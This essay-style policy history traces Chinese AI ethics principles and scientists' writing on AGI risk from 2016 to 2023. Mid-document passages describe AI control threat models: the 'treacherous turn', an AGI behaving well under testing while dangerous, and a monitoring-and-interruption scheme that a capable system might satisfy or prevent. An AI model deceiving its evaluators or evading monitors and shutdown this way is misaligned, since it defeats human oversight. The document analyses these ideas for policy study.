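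The other 14 principles are similarly vague. The Beijing AI Principles do not define AGI, superintelligence or controllability. Most sentences are passive, with phrases such as "should be encouraged" or "should be considered", so it is seldom clear who is responsible. Nobody has to test a system before releasing it, report an accident or shut down a system that misbehaves, and no organisation is assigned to check. "Subdivision and Implementation" leaves the details to later guidelines. greentfrapp thought the brevity and general language might mean that little effort went into the document.

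Principles elsewhere were no more enforceable, so comparing the wording is fairer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, released its AI principles three days before the Beijing principles. They call for AI that is robust, secure and safe, but do not mention AGI or superintelligence. The *Asilomar AI Principles* of 2017 are much more direct than either text. They call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" and for strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves, and state that superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

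BAAI's clause therefore falls between what governments were willing to say in 2019 and what worried scientists had already said. That is roughly what one would expect from a state-backed institute whose lead drafter was a worried scientist. People signed the Asilomar principles as individuals, whereas two leading universities and two national research institutes signed the Beijing text.

### The expert committee's eight principles

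The MOST committee published its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* on 17 June 2019, and DigiChina published an English translation the same day. One purpose given in the opening paragraph is to ensure that AI is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", which was Xi's phrase.

Six of the eight principles are general AI ethics: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, shared responsibility, and open collaboration. The committee was more specific than BAAI in places. It asked for "an AI accountability mechanism" that would set out the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries. It did not mention an AI race, but it called for an international consensus on AI governance "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". This condition would let any government decline a rule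 it disliked.

The fifth principle, "Secure/safe and controllable", is about as strong a statement of human control as BAAI's "Control Risks". Under it, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and over time people should be able to audit, supervise and trace them. The committee also wanted China to form "AI security assessment and management capabilities". The State Council had already promised almost exactly this for 2025, so the committee was partly restating an existing target.

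The clause on future AI comes at the end, under "Agile governance". The committee wrote that people should keep studying and trying to foresee "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", and should make sure that AI always develops in ways that benefit society. BAAI's long-term clause has the same two parts in the same order, research on potential risks followed by a promise that AI will always be beneficial. The close resemblance suggests a common origin. Zeng sat on the committee and could easily have brought the idea from BAAI, though the committee did not credit BAAI.

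The national principles left out the Beijing principles' references to AGI and superintelligence. "Increasingly advanced AI" could include both, but it could equally mean improved face recognition. The other members may have thought AGI too speculative for a ministry's committee, or they may have wanted language that would not become outdated. The clause does not quite qualify as a statement about advanced-AI risk, but it does show that the idea of preparing for more capable systems was acceptable at a higher level than BAAI.

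The committee's text also carried more authority. In 2021, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, called it the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics so far. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the principles as enacted by the central government, which is too strong a description of soft law signed by an expert committee. AGORA's own summary calls them "aspirational".

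Li Meng, a vice-minister at the science ministry, did embrace them at BAAI's conference that October. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reports Li as saying that the committee and its principles showed China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI. They appeared in a list of ways the ministry was carrying out the 2017 plan, which also included 15 open innovation platforms run by leading AI companies and six pilot zones for AI development.

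China's AI industry was writing principles at the same time. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a separate body from the similarly named AITISA, had published a draft pledge on self-discipline on 31 May. DigiChina translated that on 17 June too, so its followers could have read two new Chinese texts on AI ethics that day. It noted that the pledge contained the phrase "secure/safe and controllable".

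### How English-language readers took them

Xinhua's English report of 26 May set the pattern for much of the coverage. It quoted Zeng on the "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society" and went through the principles on human values, privacy, inclusion and jobs. It left out the clause on AGI and superintelligence, so an editor abroad who relied on the state news agency would not have known about it.

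MIT Technology Review was interested in the contrast between the principles and Chinese surveillance. It wrote that readers could easily dismiss the talk of privacy and freedom as "disingenuous", but saw "a surprising willingness to discuss such issues within Chinese policy circles". It also spoke to Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor in Beijing who co-chaired a World Economic Forum council on AI. Lee said the council had discussed how similar the Chinese principles were to Western ones, which "makes us quite optimistic". Finadium's long extract, on a site for the finance industry, does not mention AGI. Neither does *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a note of 5 June by the law firm CMS that combines Xinhua's report with MIT Technology Review's.

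TechNode did notice the reference to AGI and superintelligence. It considered the Beijing principles more substantive than the OECD's, partly because they "even" acknowledged these risks, but its article soon moved on to surveillance. It also said that few people outside China knew of Baidu's and Tencent's statements on AI ethics, most of which were in Chinese, and that BAAI had invited foreigners into the discussion by publishing in English.

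The full text also reached European specialists. *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*, a German data protection journal, reprinted it without comment in its October issue as *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). The reprint includes the long-term clause. It opens with the same sentence as TechNode's article, including the date of 28 May, which is three days too late, so the editors had either copied TechNode or used the same announcement. The principles on privacy and consent suited the journal, but few of its readers would have been looking for news about superintelligence.

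The principles did get attention in the West. A magazine, a law firm, a trade fair and a journal there all covered them within five months. Their readers learned that Chinese scientists had written about privacy, but had to read TechNode or the full text to learn that the principles also addressed AGI.

### How surveys of AI ethics handled Chinese texts

Scholars were meanwhile counting and comparing such documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 of them in a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. Twenty came from the United States, 14 from Britain, four from Japan and none from China.

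The 2019 texts are missing mainly because of timing. Jobin and colleagues stopped searching on 23 April, a month before BAAI published. But several Chinese documents already existed, including white papers from CESI and CAICT and the principles Baidu and Tencent had announced. The team accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and searched Google with English phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They acknowledged that "a language bias may have skewed our corpus towards English results".

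Translations could qualify for the survey, since its 84 documents include an unofficial English version of a Japanese government report. DigiChina's excerpts from the CESI paper had been online for ten months and discussed ethics at some length. It is uncertain whether they would have met the other criteria, and a title about "standardization" would not have helped anyone searching for principles.

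Jobin and colleagues warned that the global debate might not be happening "in equal measures", and gave Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia as examples of regions with too few documents. Surprisingly, they did not remark on the absence of China, which had the world's second most prominent AI industry. A reader could easily have concluded that China had produced no AI ethics guidelines.

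Later work covered Chinese AI principles better. Burle and Cortiz chose BAAI's principles to represent Asia in *Mapping Principles of Artificial Intelligence*, a Brazilian comparison of six sets. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) is entirely about Chinese policy, ethics and regulation. MERICS (2021) published a timeline of documents from the Chinese government, academia and industry, including a set of principles on AI for children that BAAI had added in 2020. By then, scholars could read plenty about Chinese AI ethics in English.

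### The charge that the principles were for show

TechNode found it "hard to take [the principles] seriously", although it thought the drafters had probably written in good faith. They had written that human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights should be sufficiently respected", while the Chinese state was running mass surveillance aimed at particular ethnic groups. TechNode also cited AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity, which state-funded researchers had published in August 2018, and Alibaba's recent extension of its smart-city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 facial recognition cameras.

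As an objection to the privacy clauses, this seems to me to be unanswerable on the evidence of 2019. 

State surveillance is less relevant to the clause about AGI. A government that spies on its citizens can still oppose a machine that would escape its control, and might be especially keen to avoid one because it values control so highly. But respecting privacy would have required Chinese officials to give something up in 2019, while encouraging research on superintelligence required almost no sacrifice. The clause is therefore poor evidence of how they would act if safety required a large one.

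The evidence about Zeng is better, because Zeng kept returning to the subject. Zeng signed the extinction statement of 2023 and raised the danger at the UN Security Council that July. By 2025 Zeng was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025). In *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview, Zeng explains why safety should be the top priority. This doesn't prove what Zeng believed in 2019, but seven years of attention to the subject make it unlikely that Zeng added the long-term clause just for show.

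The 2020 paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues came closest to a reply. Three of its five authors held posts at Cambridge, and Zeng was one of two from the Chinese side.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that mistrust between China and the West comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. They drew on a July 2019 workshop where several participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese people.

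On privacy, they pointed out that the Chinese government had banned more than 100 apps for misusing personal data. They cited scholars who had found that the social credit system, which Western media often described as a single score for every citizen, was a patchwork of separate schemes, with most of the scores coming from financial institutions. They also argued that countries can agree on practical rules without sharing the values behind them, as with some arms treaties.

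The point about social credit corrects an error, but the one about apps doesn't answer TechNode's complaint, which was about the state, because the bans restrained companies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues mentioned the tracking of Uyghurs only in a list of causes of mistrust, next to American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal justice. They conceded that "deep and fundamental disagreements" would remain over the relation between the individual, society and the state, where the charge of hypocrisy is strongest.

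The paper also cites the Beijing principles as evidence that China and the West share many concerns. Zeng, the principles' lead drafter, co-wrote the paper, so he was in effect citing his own work. One of the surveys the paper references for the overlap, by Jobin and colleagues, contains no Chinese document, but the overlap is plain to anyone who reads the texts side by side. As examples, it quotes BAAI's words on benefiting humankind, privacy and rights, and fairness and transparency. That passage leaves out AGI and superintelligence, even though Zeng was a co-author.

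The paper recommended that academics translate key documents, publish in several languages and exchange researchers. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk records that the American broadcaster CNBC covered it. About two and a half years after publication, Miranda Gabbott wrote in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the paper had received "surprisingly little attention" outside academic circles.

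## Chinese scientists' writing on the dangers of AGI, 2016 to 2021

The Beijing principles of 2019 said that AGI might carry risks but did not describe what could go wrong. Two years later, seven computer scientists at Peking University did so in some detail in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021). They explained how an AGI might keep improving itself until people could no longer control it, and concluded that if such an "intelligence explosion" happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The last of the seven listed on the paper was Gao Wen, who had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018.

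This paper is plainly a statement about the risks of advanced AI, and probably the clearest that senior Chinese scientists made before 2023. It is muddled in places, and much of its argument comes from *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford.

### The paper and its English versions

*Strategic Study of Chinese Academy of Engineering*, the academy's journal, received the seven-page paper in April 2021 and put it online on 1 June. The academy funded the work through an advisory project on AI whose Chinese title contains both *anquan* (safety or security) and *zizhu kekong*, the phrase for technology that China can supply for itself. The project that produced the warning about uncontrollable machines was therefore at least partly about self-sufficiency.

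The paper's Chinese title uses the term *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能), literally "strong AI", which the authors translate as AGI. Philosophers have long used "strong AI" for a machine that has a mind, as opposed to one that only behaves as if it had. This may be partly why consciousness is so prominent in the argument.

English readers could find an abstract from the start. In it, Liu and colleagues mentioned "significant security risks" and the uncontrollability of an AGI's "autonomous consciousness", but the intelligence explosion and the word "catastrophic" appeared only in the paper itself. The journal's full English translation is undated. Brian Tse, the founding director of Concordia AI, contributed to it with Kwan Yee Ng and others. The translators used "security" for *anquan* throughout, so the English text is about "AGI security" where a Western researcher would expect "AI safety".

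Tse already knew the Western researchers most likely to care. Tse (2019) discussed Chinese perspectives on AGI and possible routes to international coordination in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, a talk at a conference on beneficial AGI that January. So some specialists abroad had heard about Chinese thinking on AGI more than two years before the Peking University paper.

### How control could be lost

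Liu and colleagues begin by contrasting AGI with narrow AI. They write that an AGI may have consciousness, values and even biological instincts, and could become a "machine with a soul". They say it will obey orders at first but will tend to make its own decisions over time, and that nobody knows whether those decisions will respect human interests, including survival.

They see danger in models that people cannot explain, in unreliable algorithms and hardware, and in a consciousness that people cannot control. If doctors do not know which factors a diagnostic system used, for example, they can only estimate its reliability statistically, and cannot confirm whether something other than its intended objective influenced the result.

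On reliability, Liu and colleagues cite past accidents. A European rocket failed because its hardware could not hold a number as long as the one it received, and they blame the "flash crash" on Wall Street on a false assumption in an automated system. TC260, the standards committee, had covered black boxes and unforeseen situations in 2019, so these concerns about reliability were already familiar in China.

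The discussion of uncontrollable consciousness goes much further than TC260 did. It describes an initial system that people design and can control well. The system then begins to write the rules of its own development, possibly much more efficiently than people could, and through this recursive self-improvement comes to understand far more than its makers do.

Liu and colleagues borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec to show when this might start. Human skills form a landscape, with the tasks that computers find hardest on the highest ground, and the abilities of computers are a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of AI itself. Computers then replace people in the research that makes computers more intelligent, and nobody can permanently guarantee that the algorithms those computers design will be reliable.

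The paper next discusses what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". In Bostrom's version, an AI system with goals its makers would dislike has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they could switch it off. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to resist. Liu and colleagues put this less exactly. They say there is no need to worry while people can control AI, but that it will be hard to judge whether an AI will keep obeying once it is conscious and surpasses people in every ability.

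They are more precise about testing. They treat people and an AGI as a "principal" and an "agent", like the owner of a firm and a hired manager whose interests may differ from the owner's. Because an AGI can analyse its situation and vary its strategy, people could not infer from its good behaviour in early tests that it would be reliable later. CESI and TC260 had worried that a system might fail in circumstances its engineers had not foreseen, but the concern here is that a system might pass every test and still be dangerous, which would make testing much less useful as a safeguard.

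### The proposed remedies

While AGI is still a research problem, Liu and colleagues want scientists to study how models work, using mathematics and brain science, and to standardise designs, training methods, datasets and security guarantees. They also want strict limits on an AGI's values. Their most concrete proposal divides the system into a "value network", which guides its reasoning, and an "action network", which acts. They think restricting the reasoning would be extremely difficult, so they would impose explicit rules on each action instead. Monitoring software would compare the system's behaviour with what people expect, and an outside mechanism would interrupt the system if it acted against the intended values.

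This seems a sensible way to supervise a system less capable than its supervisors. It seems less likely to restrain the AGI that the same authors describe, because a system able to change its strategy under testing could presumably also choose actions that satisfy the rules, or prevent the interruption.

For the stage when people use AGI, they recommend choosing its motives in advance, and discuss four ways of doing so, all from Bostrom:

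- Direct specification: programmers write down rules or goals. The trouble is exactness, because a system whose goal is to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles.
- Domesticity: programmers give the system modest ambitions, so that it limits its own activity.
- Augmentation: programmers start with a system whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent, though its motives may not survive the change.
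- Indirect normativity: programmers specify a process by which the system works out for itself what standards to follow.

None of these fully satisfied them, so they turned to giving an AGI human values. They call evolutionary algorithms, which generate many sets of rules at random and keep those that score well, a "feasible route". But in the next paragraph they write that human values took millions of years to evolve and that only whole-brain emulation, simulating an entire brain on a computer, could reproduce them. They do not explain how evolutionary algorithms could then be feasible.

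Their conclusion contains a similar conflict. They want an AGI to serve people passively and not to learn on its own initiative, but earlier they recommended building it on meta-learning, a technique for teaching a system how to learn. They also call for international cooperation and more training of Chinese specialists, but they do not propose that anyone stop working on AGI.

### The debt to Bostrom and the trouble with consciousness

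Liu and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* for the treacherous turn, the motives and the obstacles to brain emulation. Their conclusion does not cite the book but also follows it closely. Bostrom opens a chapter on the control problem by supposing that catastrophe may be the default outcome of an intelligence explosion. He then asks how people might avoid it, and whether they could set the starting conditions to keep the results within an acceptable range. Liu and colleagues make the same points in the same order and recommend a "controlled intelligence explosion". The main difference is that they write "inevitably" where Bostrom only suspected that catastrophe was the default.

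Even in their version, the catastrophe follows only if there is an intelligence explosion, and "default" means what happens if nobody takes effective precautions.

Sheehan also points out that these arguments were not especially new. Because they were borrowed, the paper is poor evidence that Chinese scientists reached the same conclusion independently. The warning could still be sincere, since many Western scientists also came to the subject through Bostrom.

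Liu and colleagues depart from Bostrom mostly by giving consciousness a larger role, which weakens their argument. A system can resist being switched off without feeling anything, as long as it pursues a goal competently and recognises that it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Tying the danger to consciousness also makes it easy to reply that machines are not conscious, so there is nothing to fear.

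The meaning of "consciousness" also shifts within the paper. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the newsletter site Logogram, points out that the word refers in one place to a desirable ability to learn as people do, and elsewhere to the quality that lets a machine evade control. The essay calls the paper "rather meandering" and doubts that its proposals amount to a serious research plan. This criticism is harsh but fair about the remedies, though the passage on testing deserves more credit.

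### What Gao's name adds

This mattered beyond academia because of Gao's position. Sheehan notes that Gao had lectured to the Politburo and sat on several high-level bodies advising the government on science and technology.

But the paper is weaker evidence of Gao's own thinking than his name on it might suggest. Its 23 references include four works by his co-author Huang Tiejun and none by Gao, and Huang's interests in brain-like computers and brain emulation recur throughout the text. The order of the names doesn't show who wrote what, and Gao may have supervised the work or simply approved it. According to Sheehan, he later lectured on the subject, so he seems to have done more than lend his name. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. Someone who holds that view can still expect a catastrophe if AGI arrives, but has little reason to treat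 the risk as urgent.

The connection with the Politburo is weaker still. Gao's lecture came two and a half years before the paper, and there is no evidence that the party's leaders heard the paper's argument then or later. The academy's advisory project is a more plausible route to officials, because such projects are meant to advise them, but an official could have read the project's conclusions on self-sufficiency and skipped the seven pages on AGI. Sheehan judged that it was at first unclear whether concerns like Gao's were reaching government discussions at all.

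### Other Chinese writers on AGI

In early 2015, a translation of a long essay on superintelligence by the American blogger Tim Urban spread widely on WeChat, China's main messaging app. William Wang, an AI researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, responded that June with a sceptical column, *奇点理论*, asking in its title whether the theory of a technological "singularity" is science or junk science. He complained that Urban's essay contained scientific fantasies and hand-drawn charts without real data, and had alarmed ordinary readers.

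Huang had published a newspaper article that January, summarised in the Logogram essay, on whether people could build a "super brain". He saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matched or surpassed the human brain, and expected that by 2025 it would be clear whether machines could do so. He mentioned recursive self-improvement as one of the machine's advantages. He hoped that a super brain would be less narrow-minded than people and would help humanity overcome its physical limits, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

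In early 2018, Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page essay on AGI in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Zhou argued that recent progress came from narrow AI, that mainstream researchers were not aiming at AGI, and that they should not actively pursue it because of "various concerns". Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence.

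The summary comes from a paper that Huang co-wrote and does not describe Zhou's concerns, so it is unclear from this whether Zhou feared extinction or something milder. But Zhou advised scientists to leave AGI alone, a more cautious position than that of the 2021 paper, in which Huang endorsed a prediction of catastrophe and still wanted scientists to build AGI.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, which Jeffrey Ding translated in 2018 in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*. Ding gave the essay a whole issue, which he did only for translations he considered particularly important, and asked in the headline whether Zhao was "The Bostrom of China?" Readers of the newsletter therefore knew that year that at least one prominent Chinese thinker took superintelligence seriously.

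Zhang Bo, who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, was worried about nearer-term dangers. In a 2018 article, he argued that the basic methods of AI were flawed and that true AI was still very far off. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said scientists had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines' intelligence approached or surpassed their own, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are difficult to steer and explain. He considered deepfake fraud a significant danger already, but dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons.

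Zhang's speech is about the faults of existing systems rather than the dangers of AGI, although it contains the words "lost control". Zhang also had a commercial interest in those faults as chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security.

There is less evidence about Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field. Sheehan calls him perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist and dates his first public references to AI safety to around 2020, but does not quote them. They might have been as strong as Yao's statements of 2023, or only passing remarks about reliability.

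### A survey on strong AI

In the weeks around the publication of Gao's paper, Zeng Yi and a colleague, Sun Kang, surveyed a much larger group about the same danger. They collected 1,032 valid responses from 18 May to 14 July 2021 and published the results in March 2023. Their paper, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), uses "strong AI" for both AGI and superintelligence.

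About 29 percent of the respondents worked in AI, roughly half as scholars and half in technology development. Another 27 percent came from other natural sciences, 5 percent from the humanities and social sciences, and 38 percent from other occupations. The sample included 63 people with honours from China's main AI and computing societies or from BAAI. Zeng and Sun reached these people partly with Huang's help.

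| Answer | All respondents | Those with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.51% | 69.35% |

If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent of respondents thought strong AI posed an existential risk and also wanted people to develop it. Concordia AI suggested that they must have believed the risk was controllable. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the table. Many of the same people expected harmonious coexistence, so they probably took "poses an existential risk" to mean that strong AI could destroy humanity, not that it was likely to. Respondents were not asked how likely they thought it was.

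In answer to Zeng and Sun's open question about risks, respondents most often mentioned problems caused by strong AI being uncontrollable. Many also named unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Respondents outside AI were more likely than those in the field to see an existential risk. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on developing strong AI, but nearly 64 percent of them still favoured it.

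The sample is not representative of Chinese scientists, let alone the Chinese public. Zeng and Sun posted the questionnaire openly and shared it through WeChat, so people interested in the subject or connected with the researchers were more likely to answer.

Zeng and Sun's figures on timing also cannot show that Chinese respondents expected strong AI later than foreign experts did. Zeng and Sun found that 89 percent of respondents chose a date up to and including "after 2120", and compared this with foreign surveys in which 90 percent of experts expected human-level AI by about 2109 or 2118. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so the 89 percent would include anyone who expected strong AI in a thousand years.

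Despite these flaws, the survey is evidence against the idea that educated Chinese people had not thought about existential risk or did not believe in it. It fits better with the worry that people may see the danger and want the technology anyway.

### How common the concern was

Liu and colleagues admitted that China lagged behind the world's leading research on AGI safety, and that its universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had made a similar complaint in *人工智能风险研究* (2020). Wang named strong AI as a major future risk, doubted that ethical rules and corporate self-regulation could contain it, and urged scholars to establish AI risk as a field of research.

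Outside researchers agree that few Chinese experts wrote about such dangers, though they date the beginning differently. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace concern about catastrophic risk among a small group of Chinese scientists to the late 2010s. Sheehan says it emerged in elite circles around 2020. Concordia AI's report on AI safety in China, which *AI Safety in China #4* dates to 23 October 2023, places the first worries from leading experts in 2016 but calls them "more the exception than the norm". These dates are compatible if a few individuals spoke up first and the subject became respectable later.

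Concordia AI credits the 2020 release of OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 with prompting more Chinese academics to discuss the risks of advanced AI. In 2018 CAICT, a government think tank, hoped that international cooperation would help AI become more general. But in July 2021, a month after the Peking University paper, CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* recommended a cautious approach to AGI research. CSET translated the white paper into English around late August 2021, judging by the exchange rate it used.

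According to Concordia AI, the subject was still not common enough before 2023 to get a dedicated discussion at either of China's two leading AI conferences, one of which was BAAI's own.

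## Official calls to keep AI under human control, 2021 to 2023

In September 2021, two months after CAICT advised caution about AGI research, the science ministry's expert committee wrote that AI must always stay under human control. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced an international initiative containing nearly the same words. The demand had moved from an advisory committee to the head of the party in about two years, but the initiative stated it in less detail, and it never became a general rule for Chinese companies.

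The table lists the main statements.

| Date | Who spoke | Kind of statement | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2021 | MOST expert committee | Human control | Nobody |
| 16 November 2022 | Chinese government, in Geneva | Human control | Nobody |
| 28 April 2023 | Politburo | Support for general AI, with an unexplained mention of risk | Guided officials |
| 30 May 2023 | National Security Commission, chaired by Xi | AI security, without mention of human control | Guided officials |
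| 18 July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun | Human control, close to advanced-AI risk | Nobody |
| 18 July 2023 | Zeng Yi, as an individual expert | Advanced-AI risk | Nobody |
| 18 October 2023 | Xi | Human control | Guided officials |
| 1 November 2023 | China and 28 other signatories at Bletchley | Advanced-AI risk | Nobody |

### The control clause of 2021

The committee's norms contain six basic requirements, one of which is "controllability and trustworthiness". In the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that clause makes five demands:

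- humans have "fully autonomous decision-making rights";
- they have "the right to accept or reject AI-provided services";
- they have "the right to withdraw from AI interactions at any time";
- they have "the right to terminate AI system operations at any time";
- those involved must "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Someone who would rather talk to a bank clerk than a chatbot could use the rights to refuse and withdraw. The right to terminate goes further, since being able to shut down a machine would also help if it began to act against its owner's wishes. But the committee did not specify who holds this right. Presumably users hold it in some cases and operators in others, since a passenger would probably not be entitled to shut down the software that runs a railway.

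Sheehan calls the demand for permanent human control the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, were entering policy discussion. The hint is faint, because the committee named bias, discrimination and leaks of private information as the problems to avoid, and told readers not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks". Zeng belonged to the committee, so at least one member probably had superintelligence in mind, but the clause does not have to be read that way.

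The norms are soft law. The committee addressed them to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, but CSET noted that they include no explanation of how they would be enforced and no mention of punishments.

English versions appeared quickly. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces a translation dated 27 September, two days after the original, and CSET's translation followed around mid-October. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's China research institute, also shared CSET's translation with its readers in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*.

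The central government took up the demand between the release of these norms and Xi's initiative of 2023, a step that Sheehan's account omits. According to Xinhua (2022), China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a paper on AI ethics to a meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva on 16 November 2022. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) says governments should require developers to keep AI "always under the control of humans" and to avoid "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". It says governments should also keep worst-case scenarios in mind themselves.

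OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, so the official demand for human control did not begin as a reaction to it. Given the setting, the demand may have been partly about weapons, although China had already covered military AI in a separate paper in 2021.

### Two party meetings in spring 2023

The Politburo's meeting of 28 April 2023 was about the economy. CGTN's English account, *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), mentions AI just after a passage on electric vehicles and charging stations. The Politburo wanted officials to value the development of "general artificial intelligence", create an environment for innovation and "pay attention to risk prevention", but it did not name any risk.

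Jiang and Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that China's leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about AGI, and that the term had appeared in a Politburo statement for the first time. Whether the Politburo meant AGI is uncertain. Heide explains in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI". The state-run Economic Daily defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That describes more than a narrow tool, but not necessarily a system as capable as a person.

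The translations also differ on how much the leaders cared about risk. The Chinese sentence uses the same verb, *zhongshi* (重视, "attach importance to"), for both development and risk prevention. In Jiang and Feng's version, the leaders take risk prevention "into account", which makes it sound secondary. In the version from the newsletter ChinaTalk, they give "attention" to general AI but are "prioritizing" risk prevention, which makes risk sound like the main concern. Irene and Westgarth asked in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* whether Xi was a "doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to lead to disaster, and answered that only time would tell what the Politburo meant.

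Within weeks, the city of Beijing gave a partial answer in its plans for general AI. As Heide summarises them, the plans were mostly about building it, through subsidies, shared computing power, more training data and research on algorithms. They also called for independent bodies to develop ways of testing models, and for work on "intent alignment", meaning getting a system to do what people intend. Models able to influence public opinion on a large scale would need a security assessment. City officials evidently understood the Politburo's sentence as an instruction to build general AI, with some attention to safety.

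On 30 May, Xi chaired the first meeting of the party's National Security Commission since the party congress of 2022. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) contains one clause on AI, a call for officials to "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence". Heide translated what seems to be the same phrase as "AI safety governance". The context favours "security", since the clause directly follows a demand to "maintain political security". "Security" would also fit MERICS's 2021 account, in which the leadership's long-term worries about AI were economic stability, social stability and national security.

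The commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". In Xinhua's account, this instruction concerns national security as a whole and comes two paragraphs before AI is mentioned, but it could look like a reference to runaway AI when quoted in a story about AI. The Associated Press attributed to the meeting another line about keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, but that line is missing from Xinhua's English account and closely matches what Xi said in 2018.

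Despite its high rank, the commission revealed very little about how the leadership saw AI. It adopted two sets of guidelines, one on monitoring threats to national security and one on educating the public about them, but neither title mentions AI.

### Two speeches at the Security Council

Britain convened the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Zeng told the Council he was offering "my personal view", according to the official record, *9381st meeting* (2023). The other invited expert was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

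Zeng said that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". He thought existing systems only processed information and were not truly intelligent, but he feared them because people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. Such an AI "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life". In the longer term, he said, people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades.

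In his short-term argument, Zeng gave reasons to think AI could manipulate people, but he did not explain how manipulation would lead to extinction. He came closest when he warned that using AI in negotiations between countries might amplify deception and distrust, with possibly catastrophic results. His proposals were cautious. He called for a Security Council working group on AI and for humans to make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons.

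Zhang, speaking for China, thanked Zeng for his insights but did not mention extinction or superintelligence, although other speakers had already raised existential risk. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had spoken of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and Mozambique's deputy foreign minister had proposed a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

Zhang's first examples of risk were privacy, false information, inequality and employment, and he singled out terrorists' use of AI. But he later said that AI's effects might "exceed human cognitive boundaries", and that the world must keep the technology from "running away from us like a wild horse". He called on countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can press "the pause button at critical moments". The other English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang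 at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), has "stop button" instead, a somewhat stronger demand.

Parts of this came from the 2022 Geneva paper, including the calls for "risk awareness" and for warning systems. Zhang's call for leading companies to avoid "developing or using" technologies with serious consequences matters more than the button, because in Geneva China had wanted developers only to avoid using them prematurely.

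Concordia AI took Zhang's remarks on human control to suggest that the Chinese government was aware of extreme AI risks and worried about them. It seems safe to infer awareness, since a government that asks for a pause button has considered that it might need one. It is harder to establish that the government was worried, because Zhang mentioned "autonomous machine killing" in the same sentence as risks beyond human control and may have been thinking largely of weapons. Still, he said more about losing control of AI than the American representative, who spoke mainly about misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights.

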